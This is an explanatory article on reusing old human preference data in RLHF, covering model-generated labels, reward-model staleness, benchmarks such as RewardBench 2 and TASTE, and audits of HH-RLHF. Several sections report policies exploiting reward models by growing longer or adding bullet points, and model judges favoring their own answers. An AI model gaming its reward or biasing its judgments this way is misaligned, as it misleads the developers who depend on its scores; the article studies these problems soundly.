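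Model-generated labels have worked about as well as human ones in single rounds of training on everyday tasks. Models have been much less reliable judges of expert work, and there is little evidence about what happens when models label for one another over several generations.

### A labeler trained on old comparisons

A developer with a retained dataset can train a small reward model on it and use that model to label new pairs. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) tested this on datasets including HH-RLHF. They trained a labeler with 125 million or 500 million parameters on 30% of the human comparisons. For the other 70%, they ignored the human labels and had the labeler choose the better answer. They then trained a larger model on those choices with DPO.

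They gave each pair a weight based on the labeler's confidence:

C = 2 · (σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) − 0.5)

If the labeler scores the two answers 2 points apart, the weight is about 0.76. If the scores are 0.2 points apart, it is about 0.10, so a close pair has little effect on training.

With these weights, the larger model did better than one trained on human labels for the whole dataset, even when the labeler had seen only 20% of the human comparisons.

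A small model trained on human labels can produce better labels than people did. Suppose 80% of people prefer answers that admit uncertainty. A single annotator will go against the majority in one pair out of five, while a model that has learned the pattern from thousands of comparisons will side with the majority every time.

The comparison somewhat favors the labeler, because its choices were weighted and the human labels were not. Part of the gain could come from giving close pairs less weight, which a developer could also do with human labels. Without weights, the labeler's choices still beat the human labels on the harmlessness comparisons and on the combined dataset, but not on the helpfulness comparisons. A separate reward model judged the results, and each figure comes from a single run.

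The experiment also doesn't test aging, because Afzali and colleagues split the dataset at random, so the labeler judged answers from the same models whose answers it had learned from. When the models differ, a labeler can often disagree with people. If Meta had used its September reward model to label October's comparisons from recorded chats, about 43 labels in 100 would have contradicted the annotators.

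NVIDIA takes a similar risk with Nemotron-Cascade 2, because its reward model learned partly from 2024 answers.

### Expanding a human-checked core

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human checks to direct a much larger amount of labeling by models. They collected 40 million existing preference pairs, many with labels of doubtful quality, from more than 40 public sources. People carefully checked a small number of the pairs, and models labeled others to train a reward model.

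The researchers tested this reward model on the human-checked pairs to find its weaknesses. For each of those pairs, they looked up k similar unchecked ones:

- k = 8 if the reward model chose the wrong answer
- k = 8 · (1 − p), rounded up, if it chose the right one

The number of new pairs brought in depended on the probability the reward model gave to the answer people preferred. A wrong choice brought in eight, a correct choice at 60% confidence brought in four, and a correct choice at 90% brought in one. Several language models then labeled the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in their prompts as examples. Eight rounds produced about 1 million pairs.

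After that, the process ran without people. It kept pairs whose existing label matched the reward model's prediction, and language models judged the rest again. The researchers also trained a separate reward model on only the human-checked pairs and used it as a filter. They ended up with 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open reward model they tested, which had 70 billion parameters.

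The researchers ran separate tests on the first round to measure what the human work had contributed. Adding pairs that people had screened raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for pairs that only models had screened. Giving the models human-checked examples raised the score by 0.9 points more than screening by models alone did.

The benefit of human labeling depended heavily on how the annotators worked:

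| What the annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | +0.4 points |
| Also model-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | +1.1 points |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a detailed protocol | +3.2 points |

The researchers used a different set of pairs for each condition, and the choice of pairs alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from quick human judgments may be due to chance. People added clear value when they looked up facts and had code run, partly with help from models. These results suggest that a developer would lose little by replacing hurried annotators with models, but they don't support replacing careful ones.

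The human-checked pairs influenced millions of other labels, but all the answers came from existing datasets. Liu and colleagues corrected many of the labels on these old answers. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average score further, to 88.6%. A reward model trained this way may also be more accurate on new answers, but its training data includes no comparisons of them.

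### Asking a general model to judge

A developer can also skip the old human comparisons and ask a general language model which answer is better. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) tested this with PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

The labeling model reads instructions, a prompt and two answers, and is asked to write "1" or "2". The researchers recorded the probability of each number, not just which number was likelier. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.45 and "2" a probability of 0.15, with the rest going to other words. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.75 and 0.25. Because models tend to favor answers in a particular position, the researchers swapped the order and asked again. If the answer that got 0.75 now gets 0.65, its final label is the average, 0.70.

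For the main comparison, the researchers trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from the largest PaLM 2 model. Both used the same old pairs of answers, so only the labels differed. They then trained a small policy against each reward model and had people judge the results:

| Source of the labels | Summaries preferred to the untrained policy's | Helpful answers preferred to the untrained policy's | Answers judged harmless |
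|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| PaLM 2 | 71% | 63% | 88% |

The untrained policy, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, gave harmless answers 64% of the time. For summaries and helpfulness, the differences between the policies trained on human labels and on model labels were small enough to be chance, and people liked the two about equally in direct comparisons. For harmlessness, the model's labels produced the better policy. The researchers estimated that these labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

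They also tried combining human and model labels, but this gave no improvement over human labels alone. They thought other ways of combining them might still work.

Lee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on model-generated labels still becomes stale as training changes the policy. They therefore also tried removing the reward model and having a language model score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The score is

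s(y|x) = Σ i · P(i|x, y), for i from 1 to 10

where P(i|x, y) is the probability that the model writes the number i. If it gives 7 and 8 a probability of one half each, the score is 7.5.

For this test, the smallest PaLM 2 model supplied the judgments. When it scored summaries directly, people preferred the trained policy's summaries to the untrained policy's 74% of the time. When it instead labeled pairs to train a reward model, the figure was 68%. People preferred summaries from the policy trained with direct scores to those from the policy trained with the reward model 60% of the time.

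Some of this gain may come from avoiding staleness. But direct scoring also avoids the errors a reward model makes when imitating the model that labeled its data. A developer could separate the two effects by keeping the reward model but retraining it on fresh answers labeled by the same language model.

Direct scoring doesn't prevent over-optimization either. The judge was never trained on the starting policy's answers, so it can't go stale as the policy moves away from them, but the policy can still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

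### New answers to old prompts

Developers can keep an old dataset's prompts while replacing its labels. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes this approach for a family of small models designed to run on phones and laptops. The company started with about 1 million conversations from open and proprietary datasets, some of which contained preference comparisons. The model being trained wrote five new answers for each conversation.

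The two answers in a stored comparison brought the number of candidates to seven. A jury of language models scored all seven, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the new preferred and rejected answers. The stored label did not affect this choice, so an answer that an annotator had rejected could become the preferred one. In a tie, Liquid AI chose the model's own answer over a stored one to limit the mismatch that harms DPO. After filtering, about 700,000 conversations remained.

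This procedure also allows for old answers that are still better than anything the new model writes, since they can win on their scores.

The prompts can still be out of date. According to Lambert, writing new prompts is now one of the main uses of human data in the later stages of training. People can therefore influence what a model is trained on without judging its answers.

### When a model scores its own answers

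Lee and colleagues also tested whether a model can improve by judging itself. In their experiment on helpful dialogue, an exact copy of the policy before training scored the answers. The old dataset supplied the conversations, but its human choices were not used in the reward. People preferred the trained policy's answers to the original's 66% of the time.

Training a model on its own scores can work because recognizing a good answer is often easier than writing one. Lambert gives the same reason for collecting comparisons. Suppose a model answers a question clearly in three attempts out of ten and usually scores those three highest. Training on these scores can make clear answers more common without any new information from outside.

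By the same logic, a self-scoring model can't learn a standard that it doesn't already have in some form. In the earlier example of two groups who disagree about citations, it would give both groups the same policy, based on what it had previously learned about citations.

The experiment covers only one round, and the copy that judged the answers stayed fixed. If the judge changed along with the policy, a bias in the judge could influence the next version of both.

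### How quickly the human share shrinks

A developer who keeps the old human comparisons and adds model-labeled ones will end up with a dataset that is mostly model-labeled. Suppose the developer starts with 100,000 human comparisons and adds 300,000 model-labeled ones for each new generation of models:

| Generation | Human | Model-labeled | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 25% |
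| 2 | 100,000 | 600,000 | 14% |
| 3 | 100,000 | 900,000 | 10% |

After n generations, the human share of all comparisons is 1/(1 + 3n), which falls to about 3% by the tenth. From the first generation on, none of the comparisons that cover the newest answers have human labels.

The overall share of human comparisons is a poor measure of their influence on a reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a comparison pushes the two answers' scores apart with a strength of σ(r(y⁻) − r(y⁺)), the probability the reward model gives to the rejected answer. Model-generated labels tend to be consistent and therefore easy to predict. Suppose that, at some point in training, the reward model gives the preferred answer a 99% chance in every model-labeled pair but only a 60% chance in every human-labeled one. Each human comparison then pushes 40 times as hard as a model-labeled one. In the third generation,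 human comparisons make up 10% of the data but would supply about 80% of the total push, though much of it cancels out where people disagree with one another.

The human comparisons have no direct influence on questions that never came up in the old answers, such as whether citations are good. Even if the developer repeated every human comparison nine times, so that human labels made up half of the third generation's data, the model-generated labels would still determine the result on those questions.

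Human comparisons can also influence the labels that models generate. The 100,000 human comparisons affect the other 900,000 labels if the developer trained the labeler on those comparisons, but not if a general model supplied the labels. In Skywork's dataset, a small number of human-checked pairs determined which other pairs the models examined, served as examples in the models' prompts, and trained a filter for millions more, so their influence was much larger than their share of the data.

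Outsiders can't do this calculation for most current models. Lambert writes that the balance between human and model-generated preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that many teams new to RLHF leave out human data entirely because it is so difficult to collect. Even fairly open reports leave gaps. NVIDIA names the human datasets behind Nemotron 3 Nano's reward model, but Liquid AI doesn't say what share of the original labels in its preference data came from people.

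### How often models and people agree

Researchers often test a labeling model by counting how often it makes the same choice as a person. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the largest PaLM 2 model matched human labels on 78% of pairs of summaries. An earlier estimate put agreement between people on the same dataset at 73% to 77%, but the comparison favors the model because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the annotator had been highly confident, which are easier. With the best prompts, agreement was about 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

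Agreement also only weakly predicts how useful the labels will be. The smallest PaLM 2 model matched people on only 62.7% of the summaries, about 15 points below the largest. People preferred the policy trained on its labels to the untrained policy 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the largest model's labels. Many of the small model's extra errors probably depended on the order of the answers, and such errors tend to cancel out over many pairs. A labeler that made fewer errors could do more harm if those errors all favored the same flaw.

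The choice of examples in the labeler's prompt can matter too. When Lee and colleagues added eight hand-picked examples to their detailed instructions for judging summaries, agreement with people fell from 77.4% to 69.8%. Skywork's models benefited from human-checked examples, but the researchers selected examples similar to each pair being judged. Old human comparisons may therefore be useful as examples for a labeler, as long as some of them resemble the new answers.

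Models agree with each other more than people do. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, had three doctoral students and six language models judge answers to 300 prompts in Chinese:

| Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 77–80% |
| A person and a model | 74–90% |
| Two models | 90–96% |

This consistency is an advantage if the models are right, but it also makes a second model less useful as a check on the first. GPT-4 matched one of the students 89% of the time, and DeepSeek V2.5 matched the same student 90% of the time. If the two models had differed from the student independently, they would have agreed with each other about 81% of the time, ignoring ties. They agreed 94% of the time, so they mostly differed from the student on the same pairs.

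The student may have made mistakes on those pairs, or the models may share a bias. Agreement rates can't show which. A developer who gets the same verdict from five models shouldn't count it as five independent opinions.

### Judging expert work

Agreement is much lower when the answers require expert judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 comparisons in which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

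The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of the comparisons. Baig and colleagues estimated that people agree with each other on 77%. They took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair and checked whether the same proposal scored higher. On the 50 comparisons where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, the researchers agreed 83% of the time.

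With only 92 comparisons, each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable 5 scored only slightly above the range that guessing could produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on other tasks. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 comparisons between proposals written for different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each proposal answers it. This is a concern for preference data because the two answers being compared always respond to the same prompt.

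The test was also hard for people. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion when they were strongly confident, and reached 77% only in comparisons with a large gap in scores. A developer who paid one expert for a quick opinion on each pair would therefore also get poor labels. A commenter on a forum post about *TASTE* estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning, so both might do better with more time.

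Models have a clearer advantage when a judgment depends on facts that anyone could check but few people do. Anthropic's crowdworkers often rewarded answers that contained broken links. A model that can browse the web could open every link in every pair of answers for less than any developer could pay people to do it. Skywork's results support this, since annotators produced much better labels when they had tools and a procedure for checking facts.

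### Judges that favor their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than people would. Preference leakage is a similar bias toward related models, such as one from the same family or one trained on the judge's output. Either bias can lead a new model to copy the judge's habits instead of learning what people prefer.

A model judge that often chooses its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. Suppose it chooses them over a rival's in 70% of pairs. If people also choose them in 70% of those pairs, there is no sign of overall bias, but if people choose them in 62%, the judge favors itself by 8 percentage points. A developer needs human judgments to tell these cases apart, but doesn't have them for new answers once people stop labeling.

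The dataset built by Jin and colleagues is exposed to this problem. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, and its labels alone determined the preferred answers. The researchers also included a GPT-4 answer among the five for each prompt, so that every prompt had at least one good answer. As a result, four of the ten possible pairs for each prompt include GPT-4's own answer.

Suppose four in ten pairs include an answer from GPT-4, and GPT-4 wrongly chooses its own answer in one in ten of those. The errors would affect only 4% of the whole dataset, which is easy to miss in an overall agreement rate. But they would all favor GPT-4's style, so they wouldn't cancel out in training. The researchers showed each pair in both orders to remove position bias, but this doesn't affect self-preference, since the judge can favor its own answer in either position.

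Self-preference matters less when all the answers come from the same model. In the self-scoring experiment by Lee and colleagues, the policy wrote every answer that the judge scored. Adding a point to every score would not have changed training, because the algorithm depends on how much better an answer scores than expected. The judge could still overrate some of the policy's answers more than others, for instance because they are longer or sound more confident.

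The bias matters more when a model's own answers are judged against stored ones, as they were at Liquid AI. If the jury includes a model closely related to the policy, the policy's answers may beat better stored ones because their style resembles that judge's own. Using judges from several companies helps only if those judges have different biases, and the high agreement between models in *TaP* is a reason not to assume they do.

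### Errors over several rounds

When models train on labels from earlier models, their mistakes can accumulate. Suppose each new labeler copies the choices of the one before it with 95% accuracy, and its errors are random. After n rounds, the latest labeler agrees with the original on a fraction

0.5 + 0.5 · 0.9ⁿ

of the pairs. This is 95% after one round, about 80% after five and 67% after ten.

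This calculation probably overstates the effect of random errors, because training tends to average them out. A copy can even be more useful than the labels it learned from, as with the small labelers that Afzali and colleagues trained. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that the labeler makes consistently, and can make it worse.

In the earlier example of a reward model that uses only length, the longer answer won 70% of the old pairs. If this model labels new pairs and records only the winner, it will choose the longer answer every time, and the next reward model trained on those labels will favor length even more strongly. Recording probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did, would keep the figure at 70%. But people prefer the longer answer in only 40% of the new pairs, so training on either kind of label would produce the wrong preference, and later rounds would not correct it without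 another source of judgment.

Experiments have covered only short versions of this process. Yang and colleagues trained a policy for three rounds, but their labeler, PairRM, never changed, so errors could not pass from one labeler to the next. In *Mutual-Taught*, the reward model changed along with the policy, and keeping the first round's comparisons helped. Skywork's process ran longer, for eight rounds, but people continued to check pairs during them.

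Predictions about several generations of models labeling for one another are therefore extrapolations. Pessimistic predictions assume that each labeler mostly inherits its standards from the last, while optimistic ones assume that a newer model gains better judgment from the rest of its training. Larger versions of PaLM 2 judged summaries more accurately than smaller ones, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol weren't good judges on TASTE despite their strong general ability.

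## Can a fixed set of old human labels still check a new model?

A developer who no longer trains on old human comparisons can still use them to test models. The developer keeps them out of training and counts how often a new reward model, or a language model used as a labeler, makes the same choices as the annotators. The test costs almost nothing to repeat, and it checks models that may have learned mostly from other models' labels against human judgments.

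A low score is a useful warning, but a high score is weaker evidence because it only shows that the new model agrees with people about answers that earlier models wrote.

### What a passing score means

Meta's September reward model would have passed a test on a fixed set of old human labels, yet it did poorly on comparisons from the following month. Even near-perfect accuracy on old answers wouldn't be enough, since Fluri and colleagues proved that a reward model with a tiny average error can still overrate a kind of bad answer that training then makes common.

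A failed check is easier to interpret. Meta's later reward models stayed accurate on early batches of labels while learning from new ones, so learning new preferences shouldn't make a good reward model less accurate on old ones. If one version matches 74% of the old labels and the next matches 60%, the developer should look for a bug, a bad batch of new labels or a change in the annotation guidelines.

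### High test scores and poor training results

*RewardBench 2* measured how well a fixed test predicts the results of using a reward model. The test has 1,865 prompts, most of them from previously unpublished real conversations. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The labels mainly record whether an answer is correct, safe or on topic, rather than which answer people liked.

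The researchers first tested best-of-n sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model trained only to imitate example answers, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven other tests on subjects such as math, coding and factual knowledge. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the average quality of its picks was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

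They had also tried stronger models as writers, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. With those models, so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. The figure of 0.87 therefore applies to a writer that often makes mistakes, and the same test may predict less about a better one.

The researchers also ran reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, always starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT. This policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. The table groups the runs by how the reward model was made:

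| Reward model | Runs | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same family, reversed preferences in its training data | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different starting model | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same starting model, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |

The reward model with the highest score, 72.9, raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points, while one that scored 49.8 raised it by 6.1. The test identified the reward models that the researchers had deliberately spoiled with reversed preferences, but it couldn't rank the nine well-matched ones, which all led to about the same result.

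Of all 17 reward models, the three with a different starting model had made the best picks in best-of-16 sampling, so they could evidently rank the policy's answers before training. Best-of-16 sampling shifts the output by a KL divergence of only about 1.8, and reinforcement learning often shifts it much further, so these reward models may have failed on answers that appeared later in training. The researchers repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained.

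The mismatch was modest, because the three reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as Tulu 3 8B SFT and differs from it only in later training. But all 17 runs used one small policy, so the effect might be smaller or larger in other model families.

### Keeping the data and retraining the reward model

The researchers recommend that developers use the training data and settings of the highest-scoring reward model to train a new one from the same line of models as the policy, rather than simply downloading the highest scorer.

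A developer with limited resources has a reason to store comparisons as well as reward models. A reward model from 2024 is tied to the language model it started from, but the developer can use the comparisons behind it to train a new reward model from any language model. Averaging old reward models, as Wolf and colleagues do, may therefore work less well after a developer moves to a new base model.

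Retraining doesn't fix a mismatch in the prompts, though. In the last row of the table, the reward models had the right starting model but were trained only on Skywork, a set of 80,000 older comparisons whose prompts differed from those in the policy's training. When the researchers combined Skywork with comparisons on matching prompts, the policies scored 59.8 to 60.4. Matching comparisons alone gave 59.5 to 60.7, so adding the Skywork data had no visible effect.

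### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Two judges can match the same share of old labels and still have opposite effects in training. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two judges that explain their reasoning before choosing an answer:

| Test | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2, converted to pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Arena votes from 2024 | 65.2% | 65.1% |

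The researchers used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

The judges' explanations suggest why. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In one of the paper's examples, a user describes freezing during a presentation. One answer is better because it is kinder, but a judge picks it because it has a bulleted list. A label that records only the winner can't reveal this mistake, and a policy can learn from it to add bullet points without becoming kinder.

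Datasets that also store the annotators' reasons allow a stricter test of whether a judge gives the same reasons. HelpSteer3 includes such comments, and the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro combine them into reference explanations. For the other two datasets, Gemini had to invent the reasons from the labels. Gemini also decided whether the judges' reasons matched the reference explanations, so its own preferences may have influenced the results.

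NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar weakness in the original RewardBench. Reward models with higher scores were generally better, but training with them didn't always produce a better policy. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

### The same error can matter for one policy and not another

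In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small policies with 13 reward models and used a separate reward model to measure true quality. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

Part of the explanation is that reinforcement learning generally makes an answer more common only if its reward is above the policy's current average. Suppose the policy's answers to a prompt have an average reward of 0.6, and the reward model gives the old preferred answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.3. The ranking is wrong, but training will push the policy away from both answers, so the mistake does little harm.

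Shang and colleagues therefore propose a test that counts a comparison as passed when

r(y⁻) < max(r(y⁺), V)

Here V is the average reward of the current policy's answers to the same prompt. This version usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, though still not well.

The formula also shows how a fixed test can stop working as the policy improves, because V rises. Once V is higher than the reward of every rejected answer in the dataset, any reward model passes every comparison, even if it ranks all the pairs backward. The old answers then can't show which reward model is the better guide, so the developer needs comparisons between answers that the current policy might learn to write.

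### Renewing the test set

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed a human test set that developers can replace in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. It contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena on answers from 20 models. Because people keep voting on the site, researchers can collect a new set at any time, with current models, prompts and tastes. A new set also reduces the risk that a reward model was trained on the test comparisons.

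To test whether the votes predicted training results, the researchers used nine reward models to label answers, then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each model's labels with DPO. Arena visitors cast 12,190 new votes on the resulting models over six days. A reward model's accuracy on the human test set was the best predictor of these results, with a correlation of about 0.77. Scores on the original RewardBench, released earlier the same year, correlated negatively with them.

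With a sample of nine, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also found that a reward model's scores on its weakest kinds of prompts predicted the outcome better than its average score did. They suggest this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

When a test is renewed, scores from different dates are no longer comparable. Suppose a reward model matches 70% of votes from 2024 and its successor matches 67% of votes from 2026. The successor could still be better, because the answers from 2026 may be closer in quality and so harder to rank.

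A developer can solve this by scoring both reward models on both sets of votes, as Meta did with its four batches. This requires a working copy of the old reward model, which is a good reason to keep one even if it is no longer fit for training. The comparison is impossible when the judge is a commercial model that its owner has withdrawn.

Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, suggest collecting preferences on a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals. This keeps the topics constant, so fewer things change between tests.

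The 2024 votes show why renewing the labels is attractive. In tests by Lai and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 69.8% of the votes, but the newer Gemini 3 Pro matched only 62.7%. GPT-4o matched 67.7% in 2024, when Frick and colleagues tested it with different instructions. The old votes can't show whether newer models judge answers less well or disagree with voters who overlooked mistakes.

### How often people contradict themselves

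Before attributing a changed label to age, a developer needs to know how often people change their minds within days. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test with answers that drew on a user's stored personal information. Ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had first called it "slightly better".

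If each judgment matches a person's settled preference with probability q, and the errors are independent, two judgments agree with probability

a = q² + (1 − q)²

If a is 68%, q is 80%. Even a perfect reward model would then match only about 80% of the labels, so a test score of 75% would be close to the maximum.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries, in which a person gave identical content different scores. One person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time. The paper concludes that in 57% of the cases the content gave people no basis for a stable opinion, and that in 32% people could reasonably judge it from several angles. It classifies only one case as a genuine but unstable preference.

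### Which old labels last?

Audits of old datasets only partly support the idea that judgments of harm or honesty last longer than judgments of quality. The idea is a natural one, because a better model can make last year's best essay look mediocre, while instructions for a burglary remain harmful.

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 answers that annotators had preferred as less harmful in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They classified only 11.8% as acceptable, meaning the assistant refused or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were unhelpful, often because the model hadn't understood the question, and 43.7% were harmful. The researchers classified the answers themselves and read each conversation once, so the exact shares are uncertain.

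Many of these labels may still be right, because the rejected answer was worse. But they are a poor test for a current reward model, which mostly needs to tell a good refusal from an evasive or overcautious one. A reward model that agrees with them can even reward the wrong behavior. When Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models on the full dataset with DPO, the models refused 16% to 34% of safe prompts, while models trained only on the helpfulness comparisons refused almost none.

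Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 160 pairs from the same dataset, with "both are bad" as an extra option. About a quarter of the new judgments contradicted the old label, and in another quarter the annotator judged both answers bad. In one pair, a user asks whether to rob a neighbor late at night. Both answers give practical advice for the burglary, and the old label marks one as preferred.

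This relabeling doesn't show that standards had changed. A contradiction rate of one quarter is no higher than might be expected when people repeat their own judgments after three days. The annotators and answer options were also new. The researchers attributed 94% of the disagreements among the relabelers to subjective questions, different criteria or different thresholds, and only 2% to clear mistakes in the old labels.

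In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked the quality of five datasets that developers use for DPO. In four of them, a separate reward model agreed with the recorded preference in only 70% to 80% of pairs. It agreed more often in the fifth, which contains only code, perhaps because a syntax error or missing feature is easy to recognize.

No people took part in this check, and models had supplied many of the original labels, so a disagreement may be the reward model's mistake. Still, some of the disputed labels were probably poor. The researchers dropped them, along with other low-quality data, and built a mixture 30% smaller than the best of the five datasets. All eight models they tested did better on average after training on it.

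Labels seem most likely to last when they record something a later annotator can check without knowing the other answer. In *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers independently marked which human values appeared in 200 answers from HH-RLHF. After long discussions of the definitions, their agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A label such as "gives instructions for a burglary" should therefore remain usable longer than "less harmful than the other answer".

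Some judgments about safety will become outdated. RewardBench 2 leaves out several contested categories, such as subjective questions and requests that treat the model as a person, because views on how models should respond keep changing. A false claim about the past stays false, but some honesty labels were wrong from the start because Anthropic's annotators often didn't check facts. Later annotators can correct those labels if the evidence still exists.

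None of these audits directly compares how fast judgments of harm and judgments of quality age. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that the most widely used datasets rarely contain two ratings of the same answer by the same person. To measure aging, researchers would need to give old pairs to new annotators with the original instructions, have them repeat the task a few days later, and check whether the new labels differ more from the old ones than the two new rounds differ from each other.

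### An audit with 400 new comparisons

A developer can check a reward model on current answers for far less than the cost of a new training set. Suppose it matches 72% of the labels in a large set of old comparisons. The developer samples 400 recent prompts, has the newest policy write two answers to each, and asks people to choose. The reward model makes the same choice in 240 cases, or 60%. The 95% margin of error is

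1.96 · √(0.6 · 0.4 / 400) ≈ 0.048

or about 5 points. The true accuracy on new answers is therefore probably between 55% and 65%, clearly below 72%. At Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 per comparison, the audit costs $400 to $4,000. A margin of 2 points would take about 2,300 comparisons. The calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, so taking all 400 from a few long conversations would make the margin too optimistic.

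The drop could also come from closer pairs or noisier labels. To find out, the developer can have a second person judge each pair. If the two people agree 68% of the time, the highest achievable accuracy is about 80% by the earlier formula, and a reward model at 60% is well below it. If they agree only 55% of the time, the limit is about 66%, and the same reward model is close to it.

The same 400 comparisons can show whether a replacement reward model is better. Suppose the old and new reward models disagree on 80 pairs, and people side with the new one on 52 of them and with the old one on 28. The new reward model is then 6 points more accurate, with a margin of error of about 4 points. This margin is smaller than the one for either model alone because the pairs on which they agree don't affect the difference.

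An audit of this size is too small to find rare failures. If one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that the reward model overrates, 400 pairs will probably contain at most one or two examples. The developer should therefore also have people compare answers from before and after training, since training may have made such flaws common. This comparison gives more direct evidence than a rule based on the reward model's own scores, such as Meta's 65% ceiling on win rates.
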